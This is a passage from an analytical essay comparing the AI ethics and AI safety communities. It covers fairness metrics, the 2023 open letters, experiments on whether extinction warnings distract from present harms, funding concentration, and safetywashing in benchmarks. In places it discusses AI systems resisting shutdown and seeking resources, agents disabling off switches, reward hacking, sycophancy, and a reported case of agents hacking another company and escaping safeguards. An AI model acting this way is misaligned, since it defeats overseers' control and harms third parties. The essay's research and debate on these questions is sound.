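All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much, since all three can nearly hold only when the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with a human judge would not remove the conflict.

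ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore have signed the same statement in favour of fairness without either changing its position. More data about COMPAS would not have settled their dispute, because they disagreed about which kind of error matters most. Chouldechova makes a related point when she calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. People may also dispute the base rates. Crime records often count arrests, and someone who thinks the police arrest black people too readily will not accept those records as a measure of who reoffends.

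This is strong evidence that agreement on a word can hide a real conflict, but it doesn't show that every shared principle hides one. Two organisations that disagree about transparency may want different amounts of disclosure, and they could compromise. The mathematics also made the fairness dispute easier to discuss, because people could state exactly which kind of equality they would give up.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

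Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes the fullest case against the principles. He accepts that they resemble the four principles of medical ethics, but argues that doctors can use vague principles because they have four things that AI developers lack.

Doctors disagree about what health is, but they and their patients broadly share the aim of making the patient healthy, and doctors have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work mostly for companies, whose primary duty is to shareholders. A developer who thinks a product will harm its users may face pressure from management to cut costs and release it anyway.

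Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association has had a code of ethics since 1847, and doctors have revised their standards after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition. Mittelstadt finds the codes of the main computing associations short and theoretical by comparison.

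Developers also lack proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors facing a hard case can turn to ethics committees, hospital policies and earlier cases. Researchers have devised ways to build ethical values into software design, but have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not justify the specific rules derived from it. Everyone may support fairness, but a company that chooses equal error rates to measure it still has to defend that choice.

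The remaining difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose the licence to practise, while a member expelled from a computing association can carry on working as before.

Mittelstadt cites research suggesting that this last difference matters a good deal. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery had little effect on the daily decisions of software professionals and students. A meta-analysis of professional codes more widely found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes helped only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. A company gives up nothing by signing a list of AI principles, and signing may improve its reputation. It can also give policymakers a reason to put off regulation. For these reasons, some critics dismiss many of the lists, especially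 industry-sponsored ones, as virtue signalling.

Reviews of the principles support Mittelstadt on enforcement. Corrêa and colleagues classed 98% of the documents they reviewed as guidelines without legal force, and only 2% came with practical tools. Even among government documents, fewer than a fifth proposed binding rules. Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and found only four that dealt with certification for AI products. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), Tidjon and Khomh found principles from 29 countries but only 14 countries with attempts to implement them. Of the 121 implementations they list, 26 were themselves guidelines, though 20 were laws or regulations and 28 were software.

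The comparison with medicine is a little unfair, however. Mittelstadt compared a profession with centuries of practice with principles that were mostly two or three years old. The American Medical Association's first code was paternalistic, and respect for patients' choices grew slowly. Mittelstadt also says he would count the principles as a success if a regulatory framework that set clear duties towards users emerged from AI ethics.

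### How vague words can become rules

Defenders of principles reply that vagueness is tolerable as long as it is temporary, because people need some shared words before they can work out the details. If a company and a campaign group had to agree on a definition of fairness before meeting, they might never meet. Principles can also change what professionals consider normal. Many doctors once assumed that they knew best, and the principle of respect for autonomy helped make informed consent an ordinary part of the job.

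Once a company has published its principles, people can also hold it to them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors check each system against its declared principles before release, and treat any failure to meet them as a risk. That gives critics inside the company something to cite. But the auditors still have to decide what the principles mean. If Northpointe had declared a commitment to fairness and defined it as equally reliable scores, COMPAS would have passed the audit.

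The best evidence for the reply is that some principles led to law. An expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Yilma calls principles a "temporary way station" in such cases, but notes that many governments have not moved on to legislation. When he wrote, Britain had issued non-binding guidance and expected no AI law soon, and most African governments that had acted had published strategies instead of laws. It is unclear how much the lists by campaign groups influenced any legislation, and laws could have followed the principles because both were responses to the same public worries.

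Vague principles don't always develop into firm commitments. Over the past two decades, campaigners, companies and some governments wrote "bills of rights" for the internet, with a surge after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in 2013. Brazil passed a law in 2014 that included a right of internet access, but most of the other texts had little lasting effect and interest faded. Yilma thinks the same could happen to AI principles. The organisations that write them rarely respond to one another's lists, and there is no established process for comparing the lists and settling what the shared words mean.

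## The view that AI safety and AI ethics remain separate projects

Even if safety and ethics researchers agreed on what their shared terms mean, they could still have different goals. In a November 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. After going to work on safety at OpenAI, he learned that the two communities "despise each other". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) thinks Aaronson exaggerated, but that there is sadly some truth in the remark.

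Both communities think AI can do serious harm, but they disagree, mainly about which harms should get limited money, public attention and legislative time.

### The letters of 2023

The split became public in 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

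The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models from the 2021 FAccT conference. Its authors did not welcome the citation. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted, and that some people don't have the privilege of ignoring current harms.

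Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, replied within days. They called the letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary and blamed the harm on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. The two texts compare as follows:

| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | AI that nobody can understand or control, propaganda, job losses | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media, concentrated power |
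| Cause | A race between labs | Companies' pursuit of profit |
| Halt to training | At least six months | Not among the demands |
| Labels for AI-made media | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability | Builders accountable for what their products produce |
| Openness | Audits by independent experts | Disclosure of training data and model designs |
| Who should decide | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not tech leaders, nor academics who depend on their money; the people most affected should have a say |

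The two groups were closer on remedies than on problems. Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, and had proposed some of them in 2021. But they rejected the letter's account of the danger because they thought it made companies' decisions look like the behaviour of machines.

The next statement gave the two groups less to agree on, because it named no remedy and no harm that AI was already causing. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading scientists and the heads of major labs signed it on 30 May, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its single sentence put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. *Nature* soon published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday",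 which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers.

### The case from AI ethics

The most common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harm already happening. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by "Stochastic Parrots" author Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Legislators who spend a hearing on superintelligence have less time to address software that rejects tenants. Bender and Hanna also want regulators to rely on research into actual harms rather than on what the two writers consider publicity for AI companies.

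In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, take the dangers of advanced AI seriously but argue that technical research alone can't deal with them. They also point out that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

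Their alternative is a sociotechnical approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system as part of the social systems around it. Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a model that follows instructions perfectly. A test of obedience would find nothing wrong with the model, but the applicants might still have good reason to object to the instructions.

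People who use the term "AI safety" don't always mean the same thing. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias under the heading of safe systems, though many safety researchers would not classify them that way. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* discusses the suggestion that "AI safety" is better understood as a well-funded community that increasingly sets the terms of debate than as a concept. On this view, a government that founds an "AI safety" institute may adopt that community's priorities while appearing only to endorse a goal that everybody shares.

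Other critics object to the philosophy behind the safety movement. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published the best-known version of this objection in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states their thesis that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual task, has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, effective altruists try to do the most good they can with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to how actions now affect the far future.

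*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument for grouping the TESCREAL movements together. Gebru and Torres trace the movements back through transhumanism to the early eugenicists and find the same preoccupation with IQ in both. They also find that the movements share a belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom. They argue that this belief allows people to build the dangerous technology while presenting themselves as humanity's protectors.

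Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label is informative and describes the beliefs it covers as only loosely connected. The history of those beliefs also can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, because a belief can be true or false whether its origins are respectable or ugly.

Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product for its intended use, as they test a bridge for the traffic it will carry. A system meant to do anything has no defined set of uses, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. Safety researchers worry about testing too, and the *International AI Safety Report* found that tests before release had become less reliable. But most of them look for better tests, whereas Gebru and Torres think developers should stop building general-purpose systems and build ones with defined, limited purposes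 instead.

### The case from AI safety

Safety researchers usually justify their priorities by the size of the possible harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of killing everyone comes to 400 million expected deaths. Even a much smaller probability would make the risk enormous.

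Critics can reply that the 5% figure is a guess. If multiplying a guess by eight billion is enough to justify a priority, almost any sufficiently terrible scenario will outrank a documented injustice. The argument therefore depends on whether there are good reasons to take this particular scenario seriously.

Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks there are. His argument has three premises:

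- It is possible to build a machine far better than people at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search, and it would be strange if that search had found the best possible design.
- People could build one fairly soon. Häggström cites forecasts that had shortened from decades to less than ten years.
- Unless its designers align its goals with human welfare, it may pursue others. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and almost any goal gives a machine reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources.

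Häggström accepts that nobody has proved the third premise, but he thinks it has enough support that ignoring it would be foolish. He complains that critics in AI ethics rarely explain what is wrong with it. Meredith Whittaker, for example, called the risk a "ghost story". Häggström concedes that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere.

Safety researchers can also object that demands for justice are hard to turn into engineering requirements. An engineer can test whether an AI agent disables its off switch, but to make a court's software just, they must first choose between incompatible definitions of fairness, as the COMPAS dispute showed. However, "make the system pursue human values" is no more precise than a demand for justice. Researchers in both fields have made progress by choosing narrower problems, such as reward hacking in safety and error rates in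 fairness.

Häggström had also expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but he reports that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Hinton, for instance, called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that people urgently need to confront those too. Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton without that last part.

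This asymmetry may be weak evidence of which side is more tolerant, because a community that already has the attention of prime ministers has no reason to ask its rivals to step aside. If a government has only one budget for both risks, ranking one above the other can also have much the same effect as asking for the other's funding.

Häggström is less convincing on his critics' motives. He suggests that people who see politics as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to understand a disaster that would kill everyone equally. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay, and it resembles what he dislikes in Gebru and Torres, who also attribute their opponents' beliefs to ideology.

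He still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is sound, but concedes that he no longer likes using it in public debate, because people alive today have reason enough to worry about being killed. Someone can therefore reject longtermism and still support safety research, which weakens the objection to the movement's philosophy.

Häggström would like the two communities to unite against accelerationists, who think that regulation is a greater threat than AI. But in a public debate in June 2023, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts as an ethicist, joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark, arguing that AI does not threaten human existence. Torres, by contrast, groups safety researchers with accelerationists, because many in both camps hope eventually to build superintelligence. Häggström admits that the conduct of the leading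 labs gives Torres's view some support, because their heads signed the extinction statement and carried on racing.

### Testing the distraction claim

Whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harm is a factual question. If the public has a fixed amount of attention for the risks of AI, more attention to safety leaves less for ethics. But a frightening story about AI might make people more worried about AI in general, and some of that worry could draw attention to ethics.

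Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments on this in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential threats, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

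Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If the distraction claim were right, the existential headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms. These were the effects:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
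| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because testing many hypotheses produces some striking results by chance. Only the first result is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and it goes against the distraction claim. The headlines did raise participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently absorbed them.

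The one awkward result is the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the published figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, so a large fall is unlikely, at least among Americans. But unlike Study 3, Study 2 included Britons, and its participants rated one statement for each type of risk instead of all of them.

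In every group, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because critics such as Bender also worry about where money and regulators' time go, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure either. A minister could found an institute for extreme risks and neglect discrimination even though voters care more about discrimination.

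The experiment also did not test whether stories about existential risk displace other AI coverage, as when an editor with room for one AI story has to choose between extinction and wrongful arrest. The control group read nothing, so the existential headlines did not replace any others. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for a year.

Häggström describes two earlier studies. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of tackling the problems that AI ethics deals with. Outside the laboratory, Grunewald found that several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics rose substantially in the rest of 2023, after the two open letters. These measures are closer to what the critics care about, but ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, so ethics might have grown even faster without the letters.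 The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson mention are similarly hard to interpret, since companies could have made them for reasons unrelated to safety research. There is therefore fairly good evidence that warnings of extinction don't make the public care less about present harm, but nobody has shown whether they affect budgets or laws.

### Attempts at reconciliation

People were trying to bring the two communities together before the public quarrel. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Häggström cites the paper on the grey areas and continuities between the fields, which have since become more obvious in work on large language models. For example, a technique that stops a chatbot from producing racist abuse may also help stop it from giving instructions for a weapon.

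He thinks the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are now misleading, because many experts expect the decisive advances within years. If the disagreement had only been about timing, shorter forecasts should have reduced it. Instead it became much louder in 2023, which suggests that timing was never the main problem.

Sociotechnical safety research has been the most practical attempt to bring the two fields together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 between safety researchers and researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. According to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, Lazar, one of the organisers, concluded that setting goals such as "safety" requires both deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power. He and others planned further events to build up the subfield.

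The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that the two communities' different priorities and preferred solutions have led to conflict, but finds significant overlap in their shared wish for AI to have beneficial outcomes. Accelerationists want that too, so it is very weak evidence of convergence. The agenda's proposed research would be better evidence if people from both communities carried it out.

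Another approach is to redefine the field so that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as safety research, including work on biased hiring software. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines this definition and finds it in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk, since they tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. The broader definition would put both communities under one name without giving either a reason to change its priorities.

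The 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also brought the two communities together, though people who already wanted reconciliation were probably the most likely to attend.

At least one organisation on the safety side, the Future of Life Institute, has moved towards the ethics side in the problems it names. In October 2023, seven months after its letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for three US policies to address both present and future harms. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns about replacing people and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Concentrated power was one of three harms that Gebru and colleagues said the 2023 letter ignored.

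The most prominent critics show less sign of movement. In the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender accuses companies of distracting from environmental damage and exploited workers with unsubstantiated claims about their products' power. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today's harms* (2026) reports Gebru making a similar argument on 11 September 2026. The next day, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Gebru was therefore not responding to his call, but her argument shows that her view of extinction warnings had changed little since 2023.

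Some later commentary was just as suspicious of the companies but took the danger more seriously. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, suggests that a slowdown could help the leading labs delay strict laws and shut out smaller competitors. It also accepts that recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, show that existing systems can escape their safeguards. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues had treated distrust of the companies and doubt about the danger as parts of one argument, but a critic can distrust the companies and still think the danger is real.

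## The view that agreement comes from shared funding and imitation

Some critics of the AI companies suspect that agreement about AI risk comes more from money than from evidence. If researchers get their funding from the same foundation, took the same courses and may next work for the same few companies, they could all hold the same view even if it were wrong, so their agreement would be poor evidence about AI.

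### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that an outsider who cannot check a claim may believe it on the strength of expert agreement only if knowledge is the best explanation for that agreement. Experts can also agree by luck, because something misled them all, or because they decided to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

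Miller proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation:

- Social calibration: the experts mean the same things and accept the same standards of evidence. A 1994 UN agreement on population probably failed this test, because countries could interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" as they liked.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, as when several types of microscope show the same pattern.
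- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, employer and financial ties.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and none requires a shared philosophy. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics, and Miller thinks that is enough.

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of endorsing a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. One endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If nine of the ten experts copied the first, all ten endorsements together only double the odds. Most real cases fall in between, since a researcher who carefully checks a colleague's argument is partly independent.

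Miller uses a thought experiment to explain why varied evidence is not enough unless it also comes from varied people. Suppose studies of several kinds all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. An outsider might reasonably believe them until learning that tobacco companies had supported every one.

Experts can agree on something false without sharing a bias. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little interest in a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics.

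Something similar could happen with AI. A safety charity needs donors to take the danger seriously, a company may benefit if customers think its models are formidable, and an official may want a larger budget. All three have a reason to call AI powerful and dangerous, even without coordinating. But their interests differ on what to do about it, so this explains agreement on problems better than agreement on costly remedies.

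### How a community can settle too early

Researchers with no funder can still agree on the wrong answer if they settle too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2010 with a computer model of scientists who learn from each other's results. He concluded that quick access to information can lead scientists to abandon good theories too early, according to *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture on his work.

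Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%, but doctors know only the first figure. They try the new treatment on 30 patients and will drop it if it works for fewer than half. They have about a 10% chance of dropping the better treatment, and if they do, they won't collect any more results that could reveal the mistake. If three hospitals instead each try it on 10 patients without hearing about the others' results, each has about a 17% chance of dropping it, but the chance that all three do is only about 0.5%. A hospital that carries on will collect more results and can eventually persuade the others.

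The hospitals eventually have to share their results. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman says that diversity should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that it prevents them from agreeing. Either limited information or strong initial opinions can preserve diversity, but together they make it last too long.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on the model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) found that the benefit of communicating less disappears under many of the model's possible settings. There is more support for the broader idea that groups do better if they explore several options before settling on one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving teams' solutions work by keeping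 several options under consideration for longer.

AI researchers can settle too early on methods as well as beliefs. If most safety funders gave up on interpretability after the same few disappointing studies, hardly anyone would be left to discover the mistake.

### Three ways organisations grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described how organisations in the same field come to resemble each other, a process they called institutional isomorphism. It can happen in three ways, none of which requires the organisations to get better at their work.

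One source of agreement is legal pressure. The EU's AI Act requires checks for bias in the data behind high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Two companies that comply will run similar checks even if only one of them cares about discrimination.

Organisations also imitate each other, especially when they are unsure what to do. Frontier safety frameworks are a likely example. They spread from a few companies to twelve by the end of 2025, and METR's template makes them easier to copy. A company may copy a test because it has examined it and thinks it is good, but if ten companies adopt a test without examining it, their agreement is little stronger evidence for the test than the first company's opinion.

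Professional training could also produce agreement. BlueDot Impact, founded in 2022, trains people for work in AI safety. If one graduate joins a company and another joins a government institute, they may propose similar policies because they learned the same arguments.

### How the AI safety community formed, and who pays for it

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk merged into a single community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models. The student still reads the community's forums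 in their spare time, and realises how much the community now influences companies, universities and policymakers.

This is good evidence that many safety researchers did not reach their views independently. It is weaker evidence that they are unusual, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in the same depth. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* does identify one difference. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, which avoided some of academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. People inside the community have also worried about deference. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to give their own view of the future rather than defer to other people's.

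Philanthropic funding for AI safety is highly concentrated. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million in 2025, mostly from the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Coefficient accounted for more than 70% of all the funding listed. The figures are rough, include some grants twice, and exclude companies' and governments' own safety spending.

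Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, recalls strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He says that one grant officer's decision can determine whether an organisation survives, and that one foundation's blind spots can become the field's. Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit if large donors spread their money more widely, since he advises such donors and manages a fund. He also concedes that new foundations might add little variety if they hire people with the same views.

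Funding may already be getting less concentrated. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient's share will drop to about 56% in 2026, even though its giving will rise to $1 billion. But $250 million of the new money would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Lewars expects a wave of donations from people who got rich through Anthropic. Safety researchers would then depend less on one foundation and more on fortunes that rise with the value of AI companies.

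### Industry money in AI ethics

AI ethics researchers also depend on companies. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, checked computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for financial ties to large technology companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received grants or awards from these companies. The count rises to 32 if past jobs and support during their studies are included.

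These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Professors counted as ethics researchers if they had published just one ethics paper since 2015, so many were probably not specialists. Information was missing for another 16 professors, and if none of them had any tie, the share would fall from 97% to 65%. The ethics group was also no more dependent on company grants than AI professors in general, since 58% of those with known funding had received them too. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the technology companies with tobacco companies that paid for research to protect their image, but say they can't prove a similar intention. They think money can influence researchers without such an intention, because those who need grants will tend to ask questions that funders like.

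Across AI research, direct company funding is common but not dominant. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. But industry-funded papers were more likely to become highly cited, and they tended to cite each other. Acknowledgements leave out the salaries and computing power that companies give their own staff.

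Google sponsored FAccT, the ethics conference, in each of its first three years. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that ties to industry leave gaps in the research the conference publishes. FAccT itself published the paper, and its organisers considered the argument in their *Sponsorship policy review* (2023). Company funding evidently did not prevent this criticism, though nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write.

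### People who change employers

Several leading safety researchers have worked for both AI companies and organisations that test their models. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a non-profit he founded, then to the US government's AI institute. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of Britain's AI institute.

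The government institutes would struggle without former AI company employees, because few others know how to test a frontier model. People who have left a company may also know where to look for its mistakes. But when a company, METR and a government institute recommend the same test, former colleagues may have designed it together or learned it from each other.

These examples don't show how common such moves are. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a study in which 25% of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry, but it covers AI research in general. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider problem, companies' capture of AI regulation, as pervasive.

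### Safetywashing

Companies that report the same progress on safety might also just be reporting that their models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility, and takes its title from the practice of presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. Several of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, so this is criticism from inside the safety community.

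They collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores that best separates the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it to give each model a capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% means that there is no tendency either way, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

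| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers very hard science questions | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 29% |
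| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Doesn't fill gaps with stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another, so the top four benchmarks are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. GPQA is an especially awkward case because researchers use it to study scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues note that scalable oversight is popular among effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but has attracted little interest from other AI researchers. One would expect this if a close-knit community had settled on a method early, but also if it had noticed a problem before others did. The problem can be real even if the benchmark is poor.

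Most of the bias benchmarks, which come from AI ethics concerns, measure something other than capability. But a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. Safety may also have improved even where the correlation is high, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes.

Later work on AI agents has found a more complicated relationship. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test were better at labelling the records overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising harmless ones (0.16). On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

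Safety rankings also differed between benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. It is a fairly weak model, so it may have completed few harmful tasks partly because it lacked the ability. With seven models, Wang and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.64 between these two measures, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. If they had stopped at seven, other researchers might have come to agree on a trade-off that the larger sample did not support.

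*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together. Safety training made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from greater capability alone. This counts against the idea that all reported progress on safety is just progress in capability.

Many benchmarks share the same gaps. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks. For 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones. Imitation could explain this, but so could convenience, because known risks and pass rates are easier to measure. Either way, a model could do well on dozens of benchmarks and still fail in a way that none of them tested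 for.

### Young sciences and rival countries

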